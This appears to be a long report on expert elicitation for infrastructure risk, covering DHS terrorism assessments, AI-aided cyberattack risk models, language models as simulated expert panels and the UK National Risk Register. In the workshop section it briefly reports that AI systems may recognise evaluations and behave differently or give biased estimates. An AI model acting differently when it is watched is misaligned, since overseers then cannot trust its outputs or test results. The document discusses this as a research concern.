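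Suppose, with invented numbers, that a port and a water plant share one team of guards, currently stationed at the plant. A successful attack would cost $1 billion at the port and $600 million at the plant. An attempt has a 20% chance of success at the guarded site and an 80% chance at the other. Intelligence analysts put the yearly chance of an attempt at 9% for the port and 1% for the plant. The table shows the expected yearly loss before and after the guards move to the port.

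| Where the guards are | Threat at port and plant | Loss at port ($ million) | Loss at plant ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 9% and 1% | 72 | 1.2 | 73.2 |
| Port, with the old threat figures | 9% and 1% | 18 | 4.8 | 22.8 |
| Port, after attackers switch | 1% and 9% | 2 | 43.2 | 45.2 |

Using the old threat figures, moving the guards seems to save about $50 million a year, but it saves only $28 million because the attackers now prefer the plant. If an attack on the plant also cost $1 billion, moving the guards would save nothing. The fixed figures can also understate the benefit, since some attackers may give up when they see guards at the more valuable target.

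### What the National Research Council found

The department's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, in 2006, was a large event tree. National Academies Press' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* reproduces its structure, which runs from how often somebody starts an attack, through the choice of target and biological agent, to a separate calculation of the consequences. Experts gave probabilities for the branches. Several branches were an attacker's decisions, but the tree treated them as chance events, like pump failures.

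The Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review its biological threat risk assessment. The Council's committee began work in August 2006, and National Academies Press published its final report in 2008. In the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee argued that event trees alone cannot model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who choose their actions to achieve their aims.

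It also criticised how the department had elicited the probabilities. Experts find some conditional probabilities easier to judge than others, so analysts seldom ask for them in the order the events would happen. For example, an intelligence analyst may know more about what a group wants to achieve than about when it would act. The 2006 assessment required the probabilities in chronological order and relied on assumptions about which events depended on which.

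The committee concluded that the department should stop using the assessment in its existing form. A technical review sent to the president of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2008 disputed this, and enclosed a poll of risk and decision analysts and a survey of earlier work on intelligent adversaries. Both sides accepted that attackers adapt, but they disagreed about whether an expert could account for this in the probabilities of an event tree.

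Congress meanwhile asked for a broader review of the department's methods, which became the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). According to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010), the committee thought the department's concept of risk was generally appropriate but found that the way its offices applied it was often deficient, except for natural disasters, where the department's analysis was mature.

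The committee recommended that the department keep the three terms but write them as risk = f(T,V,C), meaning that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence in a way analysts still have to work out. It did not accept simply multiplying the terms for terrorism, because they are rarely independent there. The National Research Council also told the department to build a strong social science capability, which would help in cases like the example of the guards, where the missing quantity was how people would react.

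### Cox's critique and the replies

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, had made a similar case against the formula in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2008. One of his objections is that multiplying averages, even accurate ones, understates the risk when threat and vulnerability rise and fall together. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that a group has help from inside a plant or has none. With help, the chance of an attempt is 20% and the chance of success is 80%. Without it, they are 2% and 10%. The average threat is 11% and the average vulnerability is 45%, which multiply to about 5%. The correct figure is the average of the two products, 16% and 0.2%, which is 8.1%. Multiplying the averages therefore misses more than a third of the risk.

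Cox also argued that a ranking of targets by risk does not show where spending will reduce risk the most. The top-ranked target may be too expensive to protect, while one measure, such as a spare transformer shared by several utilities, may reduce the loss at many low-ranked sites. The threat term is also ambiguous, because the probability of an attack depends on what the attackers know, including about the defences.

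Cox preferred models with two levels, in which the defender works out the attackers' best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. In the invented example, let the guards spend a share q of nights at the port, chosen at random, and the rest at the plant. The expected loss from one attempt, in millions of dollars, is:

port: 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.6q)

plant: 600 × (0.2 + 0.6q)

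The two expected losses are equal, at $375 million, when q is about 0.71. If the guards always stayed at the port, attackers who knew this would go to the plant and cause an expected loss of $480 million per attempt. With the random schedule, the defender does not need to know which site the attackers prefer, but it still needs experts to estimate the chances of success and the size of the losses. A defender who knew that a group cared only about the plant could do better by keeping the guards there, which would cut the expected loss to $120 million.

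GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists several papers by analysts who replied to Cox or took up the same problem. John Hall titled his comment *The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory*. Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley built a model in which the defender invests, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender responds, but they used illustrative data. Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended probabilistic risk analysis as one useful method among several and doubted that any single method would be enough.

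Gerald Brown and Cox answered that even perfectly calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because attackers may have better information. Suppose each of ten sites independently has a 10% chance of a hidden weakness. An expert who rates each site's vulnerability at 10% is perfectly calibrated. But attackers who can inspect all ten sites have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of finding at least one weakness, and will attack there. The expert's 10% would apply only if they picked a site at random.

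A more modest remedy is to keep asking experts about the threat, but make their estimates conditional on the defence. An analyst would ask how likely an attempt is at each site if the guards are at the plant, and again if they are at the port, which gives the first and last rows of the table. Three guard teams can cover ten sites in 120 ways, so asking about each site under each arrangement would take 1,200 questions. In practice, analysts can ask only about the few arrangements that officials are seriously considering. Merrick and Parnell compared several methods on one container-screening problem and found that judging how attackers will adapt is a complex task for experts. Game-theoretic models help by splitting the task into questions about the attackers' aims, resources and beliefs.

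Experts' skill at answering most questions about deliberate attacks is untested because nobody can write good seed questions for them. The case for modelling the attacker's choice is strong, but it rests on logic and worked examples rather than a record of better predictions.

### Splitting an AI-aided cyberattack into factors

Cyberattacks are common enough to leave some data, but there is little data on how much AI adds to the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models intended to estimate this. Nearly half of the team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Two of the models cover sabotage of critical infrastructure by a highly capable state-backed group, one at a small facility and the other at a large one.

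Each model estimates expected yearly damage by multiplying four factors: the number of groups that carry out this type of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The first two make up the threat term, the third is vulnerability, and the fourth is consequence. If AI doubled all four, the expected yearly damage would rise sixteenfold.

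The team broke the probability of success down into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad objectives, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model does, and the probability of each step is conditional on the one before. The team first estimated all the factors assuming that attackers get no real help from AI, using incident reports, police and security-company data, and one expert reviewer per model.

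It then used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to link AI systems to the factors. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the purpose is to let a regulator say that a system scoring above some level on a benchmark implies, with 90% confidence, more than a stated amount of damage a year.

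The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted, about the same rate as in the Australian aircraft study. The experts considered one scenario, in which criminals encrypt the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom. They followed the IDEA protocol, with an online workshop between the two rounds. In each round, every expert gave 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty.

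To combine the answers, the computer repeatedly picked one expert at random and drew all the factors from that expert's distributions. This amounts to linear pooling with equal weights, applied to whole risk models. It keeps each expert's answers together, including those of an expert who is pessimistic about everything. Mixing one expert's number of attackers with another's damage would hide some of the spread in the risk estimates.

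### How far apart the nine experts were

The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of groups or the damage per attack. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit, and partly because the experts were judging systems that did not yet exist. They disagreed more about quantities as the AI system became more capable. The mean of the combined risk lay above the middle half of the distribution, so a minority of very high estimates accounted for much of the mean.

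Two experts gave odd answers. One gave a figure a third of the starting value, as if AI would hinder the attackers, and the other gave the same figure at every level of difficulty. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they might if they took their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, but was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. These correlations don't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

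In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor explained the increases. The estimates for the large infrastructure target were based on the reasoning that AI systems could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that a system able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

In the other two scenarios the estimated risk fell, which is hard to believe. The team traced this partly to the width of the ranges. Widening a range raises the mean, as in the pipe-break study, and narrowing it lowers the mean. If a log-normal 90% range shrinks from a factor of ten either side of the median to a factor of two, the mean falls by about 60% even though the median stays the same. An expert can therefore seem to predict less damage just by being more confident.

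The team used both benchmarks even for steps that neither tests, such as deceiving employees. The highest setting in the models is a system that solves every task on a benchmark, so two systems that do so look identical even if one is far more capable. When the team ran its calculations in October 2025, the best scores were below that maximum, at about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The results for "current" systems describe that month, not late 2026.

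The models also keep defences fixed, because the team expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The team assumed, too, that attackers could get round any safeguards in the AI systems. These assumptions may be reasonable for a year or so. After that, the estimates have the same flaw as the old threat figures in the guard example, because companies that see more attacks will buy better protection. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the models to compare risks.

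### Language models as panellists

The nine experts needed weeks for one scenario. For the other eight, including both infrastructure scenarios, Murray and colleagues took the estimates from a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five invented personas with different security backgrounds and asked each for estimates and reasons. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values, but no human panel has estimated the infrastructure factors.

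The team could compare human and simulated experts only on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 1/37 as large. For the whole scenario, the human panel's estimated increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did, and they sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI system.

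*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, February 2026, later revised) tested the idea more thoroughly. Fritz also worked on the December models, so the two projects are not fully independent. The method imitates a Delphi study. Five personas played by a language model give estimates and reasons, another copy of the model summarises them without names, and the personas revise their estimates. Replicating the ransomware panel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

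Nobody knows the true values in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on quantities that can be checked. They used published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which show how many tasks various AI systems solved. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The typical error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

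The estimates depended on relevant evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. Memory did not explain the success, because the language models made errors about three to four times as large when asked to recall the Cybench scores without any other information.

These tests resemble seed questions and share their weakness, since most of the hidden scores lay among scores the panel could see. On one benchmark, the largest errors came where the hidden system had outperformed all the others and the panel had to extrapolate. Estimating what attackers will do with a much stronger AI system is entirely extrapolation. The ranges also reflected uncertainty poorly, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

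Lorenz and Fritz then compared their panels with three groups of human experts. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed at one step of a cyberattack with help from AI. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's differed from one panel's by only 5 points. On the ransomware scenario, the language models' answers were again close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI system, and its last row is the product of the two rows above it.

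| Quantity | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out the attack | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in all | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The choice of language model changes the total nearly twentyfold. Both models gave similar reasons, including that police and a crowded criminal market limit attackers, so readers can't use the reasons to tell which total to trust. Changing the persona mattered less, so five personas on one model are closer to one expert than to five. After one round of feedback, personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points.

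The written record did help with a different problem, a misread question. According to the worksheet for the ransom question, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the average payment, but four of the five personas on each language model started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. When the researchers reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. In the original run, one Claude persona had read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but it cut its answer to $275,000 after seeing that the others were far lower. Feedback can spread mistakes among people in the same way.

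The third comparison repeated an expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 observations made after the original study and ran it again, which lowered its medians by 11% to 28%. A human panel would have to reconvene to update its estimates, and its members would remember their first answers.

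### Doubts from the 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its authors work at SaferAI. The participants wanted language models tested as panellists because few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing. They found the early results promising but raised doubts that better correlations would not remove.

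Using a language model to estimate the danger from AI is circular, because the model belongs to the same class of systems that it is assessing. As these systems become better at recognising when people are evaluating them, their answers could become biased in ways that are hard to detect. There are also no true values to check the estimates against, and disagreement among human panels makes this problem worse. Policymakers may also trust a number from software less than one from named experts, even if the software forecasts equally well. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining software with human experts, with people overseeing the estimates.

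For infrastructure, language models may be most useful in preliminary work, such as finding ambiguous questions, as in the ransom example, and showing which inputs matter enough to need a human panel. An error at that stage wastes a little time. It is harder to justify basing a safety decision on estimates that nobody has shown to be accurate outside the range of known data.

Participants also worried about the risk models that use the estimates. They noted that AI systems have solved some benchmarks almost completely, and that some may behave differently when they notice a test. Most risk models assume that their inputs are independent, but an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, and there is data for few of them.

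The workshop also returned to the problem of defenders who adapt. Modellers could add the defenders' responses step by step over time, but someone would have to estimate more numbers for each response. They could instead keep the models simple and redo them often. Cheap language-model panels would make this easier, although participants thought the field lacked the money and staff to keep up. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different assumptions. If all of them rank the same protective measure first, a utility can act on the ranking even when the estimated damages differ widely.

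### Infrastructure damage in the survey of 272 experts

The largest recent elicitation about AI risks is of little help with infrastructure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts judged severity only for those within their own expertise. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030.

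Ten kinds of harm defined the severity levels, including infrastructure damage, physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. The experts gave one distribution for all ten together, so an expert who feared a power grid failure and one who feared a new biological weapon could have given the same answer. For weapons and cyberattacks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21% on average if current practices continued, and at 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

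The scale also fits large infrastructure failures poorly. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss to $100 billion but left the level below it ending at $10 billion, so a blackout costing $50 billion fell into neither level. They note that some experts nominated themselves and may worry more about AI than their colleagues do, and that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than practised forecasters. They also caution that the 21% summarises beliefs and is not a calibrated frequency. A grid operator who wanted an input for a risk model would need a new elicitation that specified the system, the defences and the size of the loss.

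## Presenting elicited numbers to governments

A national government has to compare risks that no single panel understands, such as a pandemic, a power grid failure and a bombing. The British government does this in its classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version as the National Risk Register. Many of these risks have few past cases to count. Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, according to the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, so somebody has to judge how likely a nationwide failure is.

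### How Britain scores its national risks

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which estimates how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. The House of Lords select committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes the process. The department identifies risks in its field and writes a scenario for each. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work, has panels of experts review the scenarios. The department then fills in a template for each risk, and chief scientific advisers and ministers approve the result. Each review panel now has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

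Departments have to describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the risk after discounting highly unlikely variations. According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this stops the government from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. But the choice of scenario affects the score, and the Lords committee called that choice a subjective judgement. For example, a blackout might have a 10% chance over five years of lasting at least a day, a 2% chance of lasting at least three days and a 0.3% chance of lasting at least a week. A department could reasonably choose any of the three, and each falls into a different likelihood band.

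The table shows the bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), with two of its examples of impact. The yearly rates are calculated from the five-year chances.

| Score | Likelihood: chance within five years | Likelihood as a yearly rate | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1 in 18 | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
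| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 98 to 1 in 18 | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 98 | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Less than 1 in 2,500 | 1–8 | Millions |

The five-year period applies to accidents and natural hazards. For terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious risks, the government uses the same bands over two years, because such threats change faster. Analysts consider the attackers' intent and capability together with the target's vulnerability, much as the US Department of Homeland Security assessed threat and vulnerability. For impact, departments score seven kinds of harm, including disruption to essential services, and combine the scores into one.

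The register then plots every risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials look for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power and water, and prepare general capabilities to deal with them instead of relying on a separate plan for each risk. Local Resilience Forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health bodies, use the assessment for their own plans.

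An organisation can reasonably score a risk differently from the national register. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, rates a pandemic lower than the register does because of the preparations it has already made, and it rates a cyber incident above a pandemic.

### What a square on the matrix hides

Unlike the members of an elicitation panel, the register's experts review a figure that a department has already written down, which invites anchoring. Their task is to clarify the figure, point out uncertainties and resolve inconsistencies. The public register contains no individual estimates, so a reader can't tell whether the experts agreed. The government does rate its confidence in each score and shows the uncertainty as lines around a dot on that risk's own page, but it leaves these lines off the summary matrix, where readers compare risks.

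The wide bands at the top and bottom also cause problems. A score of 5 covers everything above 25%, including events that intelligence agencies call "unlikely" in their standard vocabulary (25–35%). The Bureau of Reclamation's dam teams use the same word for a probability of 10%. The lowest band, a score of 1, covers every event rarer than about 1 in 2,500 a year, so a dam failure at Reclamation's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would get the same score as a reactor accident a hundred times less likely.

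An estimate for one site also needs converting before it can go into a national register. If a country had 1,000 dams, each with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing independently, the chance of at least one failure in five years would be about 39%. The same engineering estimate would therefore fall in the bottom band for a single dam and the top band for the country.

The two time periods make some comparisons misleading. A cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years scores 3. If the threat stayed constant, the chance of an attack over five years would be about 7%, which would score 4. A flood and a cyberattack in the same square can therefore differ in yearly frequency by a factor of two and a half.

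To keep the scores of some sensitive risks secret, the government groups the risks and plots their average score. Because each likelihood band is about five times the one below, averaging the scores resembles taking a geometric mean of the likelihoods. For example, if a group contains one attack with a 30% chance and another with a 0.1% chance, their scores are 5 and 1. The average is 3, which stands for 1–5%, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 30%. "Conventional attacks on infrastructure" is one of these groups, and its likelihood score fell from 4 to 3 in the 2025 edition. Readers cannot tell whether one attack became much less likely or several became slightly less likely.

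### What the Lords and the engineers criticised

The Lords committee had access to a restricted version of the assessment and took evidence from 85 witnesses. It found that the uncertainty in a likelihood estimate can span at least a factor of ten, particularly for malicious risks, and concluded that the matrix could mislead people and give them false confidence. In the 2019 assessment, each step on the likelihood scale was a factor of ten. The bands are now narrower, but there is no reason to think the estimates have become twice as precise. For example, an estimate that could be anywhere from 0.15% to 1.5% spans three of the five current bands.

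The committee also objected to the assessment period, which was then two years for every risk. Roger Hargreaves, the official who ran the assessment, defended it, arguing that uncertainty grows with time. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Shorter periods are easier to forecast, but many protective measures, such as a new flood barrier, take longer than two years to build and last for decades.

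Another complaint was that the assessment treated risks one at a time. Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, told the committee that 40% of the electricity failures his team had simulated also caused failures in other infrastructure. About 15% of homes in the country were at risk of flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk of flooding. Counting only flooded homes would therefore miss most of the people affected by a flood.

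The committee pointed out that COVID-19 had killed far more people in the UK than the 100 deaths the government had projected. That comparison is slightly unfair because the figure came from the 2017 register's scenario for emerging infectious diseases, and the same document had a separate, far deadlier scenario for pandemic influenza. The government had foreseen a deadly pandemic but planned for the wrong kind of disease, so the error was in the scenario, not the probability.

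In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the 2019 method (Royal Academy of Engineering, *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*). *Building resilience*, published in 2023, presents the Academy's lessons from that review. It starts from the engineer's habit of asking what could go wrong and then which layers of protection would reduce the risk. The Academy wanted the government to explore a range of scenarios for each risk and trace how one failure leads to another.

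The Lords committee made similar proposals. It wanted several scenarios for risks that could unfold in different ways, a five-year assessment period with a 15-year assessment for slow or rare risks, and a second matrix showing impact against vulnerability. The second matrix is attractive for infrastructure because an operator usually knows more about how long a town could manage without its pumping station than about how often the station will fail.

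### What the government had changed by 2026

The government first responded to the Lords report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), saying it agreed with the spirit of the report. The Royal Academy of Engineering's findings then influenced the 2023 National Risk Register, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023). The Academy had made 13 recommendations, and in January 2025 it welcomed the government's progress on them.

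By then the period for non-malicious risks was five years. The government had also added scenarios for risks that could cause very different impacts or need different plans, and had begun updating risk assessments as evidence arrived instead of every two years. In July 2025 it published a separate analysis of chronic, or slow-moving, risks such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The pandemic scenario now allows for all five routes by which diseases spread, not just influenza's.

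The change closest to what the committee wanted is the government's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which assesses how well the country could respond. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that it covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. They argue that it is easier for governments to define the capabilities they need than to rank uncertain risks, and that the risk assessment's minimum likelihood, 1 in 100,000 years, excludes novel dangers. Their own method still relies on judgement, because someone has to rate how well each capability would work in each scenario. In their pilot, the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities.

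The 2026 edition keeps the likelihood-impact matrix, but one change shows how much a risk's position on it depends on the analysis behind it. "Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" had the lowest impact score, 1, in 2025 and has the highest, 5, in 2026, the same as a pandemic. The government says further analysis found much more serious effects on essential services than it had expected. The risk had not grown that much in eighteen months, but a planner who ranked investments by the 2025 matrix would have put water near the bottom. The new score is probably better because it follows closer analysis, but the change also suggests that other scores could move just as far if examined as closely.

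### Rankings and studies without probabilities

In some surveys, experts say only which risks worry them most. *Critical infrastructure is at critical risk*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, reports that experts in the Forum's 2026 survey ranked "disruptions to critical infrastructure" 22nd for the next two years and 23rd for the next ten. It calls these low rankings a dangerous oversight.

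The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the items overlap. Armed conflict, extreme weather and cyber insecurity were on the same list, and all do much of their harm by damaging power, water and transport systems. A respondent who expects a storm to black out a city could express that by ranking extreme weather high and infrastructure low. A ranking also doesn't show how severe the risks are, so if every risk on the list became twice as severe, the order would stay the same. A survey like this can show what a group of people is paying attention to, and whether that changes from year to year, but a minister can't use it to decide how much to spend on substations.

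A qualitative Delphi study can offer more because its experts give reasons. In *Software Risks for Critical Infrastructure towards 2040*, Loureiro-Koechlin, Dennis and colleagues (2024) questioned 22 experts in two rounds about the security of British infrastructure and held a workshop. The experts expected more internet-connected sensors, more digital control, and closer links between systems. They were particularly concerned about poor responses to incidents, designs that lead people into mistakes, and problems that spread further because many systems share suppliers and software.

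Water plants that run the same software can fail together, like the control rods in WASH-1400. The Delphi study gives an analyst good grounds for adding a branch for shared software to a risk model, but no basis for the branch's probability. Someone would have to elicit that probability separately or find it in incident records.

Australia's government advises infrastructure operators on risk without asking them for probabilities. In *Assessing risk for critical infrastructure* (2026), the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre advises them to identify their most important sites and components. Operators can rate each by how much other sectors depend on it, how easily they could recover the service, and how long that would take. They then identify all the hazards, decide what drives their choices, prioritise protective measures and share what they learn.

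The approach suits an operator with no statisticians, and its ratings use facts that the operator can check, such as how long it takes to replace a transformer. However, the advice later returns to likelihood. The Centre says that some risks may be too rare to justify spending on, and asks operators to consider whether to concentrate on the most damaging risk or the most likely one. An operator can't decide either question without at least a rough probability, and nobody else can challenge that judgement unless the operator writes it down.

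### Repair times that outlived their panel

Expert estimates can stay in use for decades. In 1985 the Applied Technology Council, an American non-profit engineering organisation, published *Earthquake Damage Evaluation Data for California* (ATC-13). Its sponsor, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), needed to estimate the economic effects of a large Californian earthquake, but there were too few damage records for most kinds of structure.

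The project asked more than 50 senior earthquake engineers about 78 types of structure, including bridges, pipelines and power stations. For each level of shaking, each expert gave low, best and high estimates of damage as a share of replacement cost. The analysts treated the low and high estimates as the ends of a 90% range. They averaged the answers over several rounds, giving more weight to experts who rated their own experience and confidence highly. Later evidence, such as the Australian aircraft study, suggests that self-rated expertise doesn't predict accuracy, though the weighting was a reasonable choice at the time. The experts also estimated how many days each type of facility would take to recover 30%, 60% and 100% of its function.

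In 1991, ATC-25 used the ATC-13 panel's estimates to study pipelines, roads and power lines across the mainland United States. FEMA released Hazus, free software for estimating disaster losses, in 1997. Hazus replaced the panel's damage estimates for buildings with curves from engineering calculations, tests and new judgement, but kept the panel's repair times for much of the infrastructure. Editions of its technical manual from the 2020s still cite ATC-13 for how quickly roads, bridges, tunnels and many water facilities return to service, so state and city planners who run the software today are using judgements from about forty years ago.

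The manual's curve for a destroyed highway bridge reaches a tenth of normal function about 90 days after an earthquake and half after 230 days. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, however, contractors reopened the collapsed part of Los Angeles's Santa Monica Freeway in less than three months, under a contract that paid a large bonus for every day they saved. That road was exceptional, and an ordinary bridge in a poorer county might well take longer than 230 days. But the case shows that repair time depends heavily on money and politics, which the curve doesn't include.

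ATC-13 is better documented than the safety-valve figure whose origin EPRI could not find, and anyone can look up the engineers' answers. But planners get the numbers without the warnings. The panel judged Californian structures in the mid-1980s, and its members disagreed. A planner in another state who opens Hazus sees a smooth curve, with no sign of the disagreement or of the date when the answers should have been reviewed.

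### A summary a minister can use

An invented example shows what should accompany an elicited number. A utility wants to raise a substation above flood level, at a cost of £180,000 a year over the life of the upgrade. A flood that disabled the substation would cost the region £200 million, and the upgrade would prevent 90% of these outages. The upgrade pays for itself if, without it, the yearly chance of a disabling flood is above 10 in 10,000, because 0.001 × 0.9 × £200 million is £180,000. Four experts estimate that chance.

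| Basis | Yearly chance of a disabling flood (in 10,000) | Loss avoided per year | Does the upgrade pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | £18,000 | No |
| Expert B | 2 | £36,000 | No |
| Expert C | 5 | £90,000 | No |
| Expert D | 100 | £1,800,000 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | £486,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 5.6 | £101,000 | No |
| Weighted by seed questions (B 60%, C 40%) | 3.2 | £58,000 | No |

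An official who showed the minister only one of the last three rows would in effect have made the decision. With the whole table, the minister can see that the decision depends on whether to believe Expert D. The table should also include each expert's quantiles. If D's 90% range ran from 5 to 360 in 10,000, then even D would see roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true figure was below the break-even point.

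Experts often disagree because they made different assumptions. Perhaps A, B and C assumed that an old flood wall upstream would hold, while D had seen it leaking. If the summary includes this, the minister has a third option, which is to have the wall inspected. If the four experts are equally likely to be right and the inspection would show for certain whether D is right, inspecting first is worth about £99,000 a year, the average cost of building an upgrade that turns out not to pay for itself. That may be far more than the inspection costs.

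The summary should also show how the result changes when the figures that the panel did not supply are varied. If a disabling flood would cost £600 million instead of £200 million, the break-even point falls to 3.3 in 10,000. The upgrade then pays for itself under the geometric mean, but not quite under the seed-question weights. If it would pay for itself under every pooling rule and every plausible cost, the official can say so, and the minister doesn't need to choose between kinds of average.

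Finally, the summary needs an expiry date, which the NRC already asks its teams to record, and a list of events that would invalidate the estimate sooner. The substation estimate might last until 2031, or until somebody repairs the flood wall, builds houses upstream or records a higher flood. Any software or spreadsheet that uses the number should show the date next to it, since later users may never open the original document.

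One page can hold only so much, and a long list of results without a recommendation is hard to use, as critics of the NRC's pipe-break study pointed out. The analysts should name the figure they would use and why, and show the others only where they would change the decision. In the substation case, they might recommend the arithmetic mean, because nobody has ruled out D's account of the wall, and advise an inspection before anyone pours concrete.

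## Judging whether the numbers are fit for the decision

The substation table shows a minister what four experts believe about the flood risk, but not whether those beliefs are good enough to base a utility's spending on. Supporters and critics of expert elicitation have argued about this for decades, partly because they have different decisions in mind.

### Why defenders want a number

Somebody will make the decision even if nobody estimates the risk. If the utility leaves the substation unchanged, it is acting as if the yearly chance of a disabling flood were below the break-even point of 10 in 10,000. An official who declines to give a number has in effect accepted one without writing it down, so nobody can challenge it.

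Tony O'Hagan, one of the statisticians behind the SHELF method, argues in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) that all science involves judgement, so scientists should make their judgements carefully and record the reasons. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* gives accountability as the reason for stating judgements openly. If an engineer writes "1 in 1,000 a year, because the drains are cracked" instead of "the risk is acceptable", a colleague can check both the estimate and the reason for it.

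Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method* (2010) summarises an article in *Nature* by Willy Aspinall, who also worked on the bridge study. During a volcanic crisis on Montserrat, in the Caribbean, in the mid-1990s, volcanologists used Cooke's method to advise the authorities. Within two hours they had estimated the chance of a violent explosion. Aspinall thought that forcing scientists to agree would, in Cooke's words, "promote confusion between consensus and certainty". He thought the method was most useful where there is no other sensible way to decide, which is a narrower claim than that it gives the right answer.

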